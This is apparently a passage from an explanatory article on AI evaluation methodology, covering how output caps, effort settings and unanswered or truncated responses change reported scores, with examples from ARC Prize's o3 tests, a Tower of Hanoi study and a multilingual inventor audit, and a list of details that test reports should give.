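accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × length²))

When r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including a form of the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

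If accumulated errors are the cause, catching them at each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for one step at a time. For each step, it samples several answers, discards those with warning signs and accepts a move once it leads every other by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. Much of that reliability came from the software around the model, so the result doesn't show that a model could produce the same moves alone.

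The output cap therefore explains only the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The failures at around eight disks may reflect mistakes in carrying out many steps more than an inability to work out the solution. Such mistakes count as failures of reasoning only if reasoning includes carrying out a known method without error.

### Missing answers from o3

In Apple's study, most responses at the point of collapse contained an answer that the software could check. Testers have less evidence when a model returns nothing, as happened in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes abstract puzzles for testing AI, ran the two OpenAI models on 100 tasks from its first set. At high effort, both models left most of the tasks unanswered.

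The table gives the published counts and accuracy for tasks the models answered. The other scores follow from these figures. The last column assumes every missing answer would have been right.

| Model and effort | Tasks answered | Score if missing answers count as wrong | Score if the tester drops them | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| o3, high | 37 | about 30% | 82% | about 93% |
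| o4-mini, high | 29 | about 26% | 89% | about 97% |

At low effort, o3 scored 41%, so high effort looks either worse than low effort or far better than medium, depending on the scoring rule. The rule matters much less for medium effort because only seven answers were missing.

ARC Prize found two signs that the missing tasks were harder than average. The answers that came back first were more often right, and models running at lower effort had tended to fail the missing tasks. ARC Prize therefore treated the 82% and 89% scores as upper bounds and kept both high-effort runs off its leaderboard. It published o3's medium-effort score with a note that it had counted the seven missing answers as wrong.

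The models had mostly failed to respond or timed out, so the output cap may not have been the cause. Comparing effort levels is fairer when it includes only tasks that the model answered at both levels. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answers.

### An audit that nearly measured the cap

A limit can also distort tests that have no right or wrong answers. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who invented the radio and other things whose inventor is disputed. They sent 1,380 prompts in 12 languages, five times each, normally with an output cap of 1,500 tokens.

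With thinking on, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 about 80%. The other responses were cut off or empty. In June 2026, the researchers turned thinking off for these two models, raised MiniMax's cap to 3,000 tokens and collected the answers again. About 95% of GLM-5.1's answers and 99% of MiniMax's were then complete.

GLM-5.1's final answers averaged 813 tokens, so a typical answer left fewer than 700 tokens of the original cap for thinking. If the researchers had kept the first set of responses, some answers might have ended after the first inventor's name. The audit would then have recorded the model as omitting rival claims when it had only reached the token cap.

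The repair changed what the audit measured, because the final results are for GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 with thinking off. Guey and colleagues state this in their method description, along with the fact that they used the cleanest attempt when they had several for the same prompt. They recommend checking how many answers each model completes before starting a large test.

### What a test report should state

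Readers can interpret a score only if they know the effort level, the output cap, the share of responses that reached it and how the tester scored them. Each of these needs some detail:

- **Effort:** The report should give the level that actually ran, since the same name means different things on different models and software can change it. According to UK AISI, when a request goes through a service called LiteLLM and the model rejects the chosen level, Inspect normally retries with the highest accepted level below it.
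- **Output cap:** The report should list any separate thinking budget or time limit beside the cap.
- **Share cut off:** The report should give this for each model and, where possible, for each level of difficulty. Timeouts, errors and answers in the wrong format need their own counts.
- **Scoring:** The tester may have counted unfinished responses as wrong, dropped them, run them again or searched the partial text for an answer. Giving the score with unfinished responses counted both ways shows how much the choice matters.

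It also helps to know how many responses each score is based on. Shojaee and colleagues report 25 samples for each puzzle size, after keeping only responses in the requested format. But with 25 samples every score would be a multiple of 4%, so the 18.2% accuracy they give for DeepSeek-R1 with eight disks must come from a different number of responses, perhaps 4 correct out of 22.

The tester can rerun the unfinished tasks with a higher cap to find out whether the cap or the model's ability was responsible. In the example at the start, suppose the model then finishes 30 of the 40 and gets 12 right. Its score rises from 50% to 62%, and the highest possible score falls from 90% to 72%. Some of the gain may come from trying again, since the length of a model's response varies between attempts. Rerunning a sample of the unfinished tasks at the original cap would show how much.
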